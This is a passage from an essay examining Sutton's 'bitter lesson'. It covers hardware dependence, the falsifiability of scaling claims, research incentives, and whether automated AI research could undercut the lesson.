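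Capsule networks pose a more direct problem for testing the lesson. These computer vision networks have more built-in structure than convolutional networks, intended to help them handle rotated objects and understand how parts form a whole. Hooker reports that they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips. Their failure to catch on could mean that the built-in structure was unhelpful, or that researchers couldn't test it adequately on the available hardware. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

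Newer chips could make this worse. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic. It recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

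Sutton could fairly reply that researchers have to use the computers that exist. Someone choosing a method today has little reason to care whether the winner was better or just happened to suit those computers, but the difference matters for the claim that general methods win because they are general. A good test would therefore give both methods equally well-tuned software and report the number of operations each one needs, as well as the time and money.

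### Is scale all you need?

Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously believe the "hard" reading of the bitter lesson, that scale is all you need, but this reading is common elsewhere. The Econlib essay, for example, takes Sutton's thesis to be about larger models and more training data, then objects that progress also needs clever algorithms. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that calling for better learning algorithms "is in no way a refutation of the Bitter Lesson". Buckner is right, since Sutton has spent his career designing such algorithms.

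Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims about scale. The weak one is that a model's error on new data falls as a power of the computation used to train it. Early measurements gave exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times as much computation cuts the error by 15 to 55 percent. This claim is clearly falsifiable, because the curve might flatten. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting by itself, since people care about what a model can do.

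The strong claim is that new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as a model's error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute this unless its supporters say in advance which abilities will appear and when. Otherwise, if an expected ability is missing, supporters can answer that the model is still too small. Some sudden jumps may also come from the way researchers score the answers. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time will get the whole sum right only about 3 percent of the time. When its accuracy on each digit rises to 90 percent, it will get about 59 percent of the sums right. A test that counts only perfect answers would make this steady improvement look like a sudden new ability.

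Both claims differ from the bitter lesson. A smoothly falling error curve shows that one method benefits from computation, but not whether a rival with built-in knowledge would do better at the same scale. And if language models stopped improving with scale and agents that learn from experience overtook them, that would count against the scaling hypothesis but support Sutton's view.

Ilya Sutskever, for example, rejects only the hard reading. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that was giving way to an "age of research". He said companies were still scaling up, particularly in reinforcement learning, but more resources alone no longer guaranteed major advances. He wants models that learn more efficiently, which means looking for a better general method, as Sutton recommends.

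### From warning to fashion

Sutton wrote the essay partly to explain why researchers keep making what he considers the same mistake. One reason he gives is that building in knowledge is satisfying. He also describes chess researchers who had spent years on human strategy and were "not good losers" when Deep Blue won, objecting that brute force wasn't how people played. Nielsen suggests, more sympathetically, that people confuse the problems they would enjoy understanding with the best way to solve them.

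Publishing adds to the incentive Sutton describes to work on short projects. A researcher who adds a clever rule can report a better score this year, while one who expects a simpler method to win in fifteen years has only a worse score to report and a forecast that reviewers can't check. So good researchers might choose hand-crafted methods even if they accept the bitter lesson.

The incentives have since changed, at least in some places. If Yousefi and Collins's figures are roughly right, vision papers that emphasised learning and scale were already getting more citations by 2015, four years before Sutton's essay. Karpathy wrote in 2025 that the essay had become "a bit of biblical text" among people working on the leading language models. To judge quickly whether an idea will work or is worth pursuing, they ask whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically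 from added computation.

OpenAI bet on the same idea early on, according to the writer Gwern Branwen, whom Nielsen quotes. It had much less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it gambled that simple methods would become powerful at large scale, and created a for-profit company to pay for the computers. Branwen adds that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose if the gamble failed. On this account, betting on scale made sense even for someone unsure that the bitter lesson was true.

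If enough people make this bet, their investment can create evidence in its favour. Hooker points out that investing heavily in specialised chips makes sense for those who expect breakthroughs to come from neural networks with ever more data and computation. Those chips then make neural networks cheaper and the alternatives relatively more expensive. Sutskever complained that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", because the recipe worked so reliably that every company followed it. An idea that sounds hand-crafted may therefore never get enough computation for anyone to test whether it scales.

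Sutton hasn't benefited much from this fashion. He told Patel that AI is "subject to bandwagons and fashions", and he counts large language models, which have benefited most from his slogan, among those fashions. He also said he was content to be out of step with his field for decades at a time.

Asking whether a method improves with computation is still a good habit, but people go wrong when they answer by judging how general an idea sounds. One open case is in three-dimensional vision. A lab at Brown University reports that TRELLIS, a model that generates 3D objects, learned from fewer than a million examples, and that models which reconstruct scenes learned from only 8 to 20 million, far fewer than the number of pictures that image models use (Brown IVL, 2026). The lab thinks 3D data could become more important as it gets cheaper to collect, but says the data's apparent efficiency still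 needs proper measurement. Someone who relied on the slogan might instead tell the lab to forget about 3D data and train on more pictures, and either side could publish a prediction now.

### The next seventy years

Patel asked Sutton what would happen once AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Patel suggested that the supply of researchers would then grow as fast as computation, so it might make sense to have millions of them build specialised solutions by hand. Sutton replied that AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by giving up human knowledge, so he saw no reason to bring in expertise from other agents. He then said, "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" and added that the lesson describes seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

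Patel's question points to an assumption in Sutton's essay. Computation has become much cheaper while an expert's time has not, so methods that need a lot of expert time have fallen behind. If computers can supply the expertise, that difference disappears. Deep Blue's team needed years to produce 8,000 chess features, but a future system might write as many for a new game overnight. People would also disagree about whether to call those features hand-crafted knowledge, since they would look like it but come from computation.

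The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Nielsen expected Moore's law to keep slowing and the lesson to lose force gradually, though he guessed that the price of computation might still fall by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. A millionfold fall would take thirty years even at the historical rate Sutton cited.
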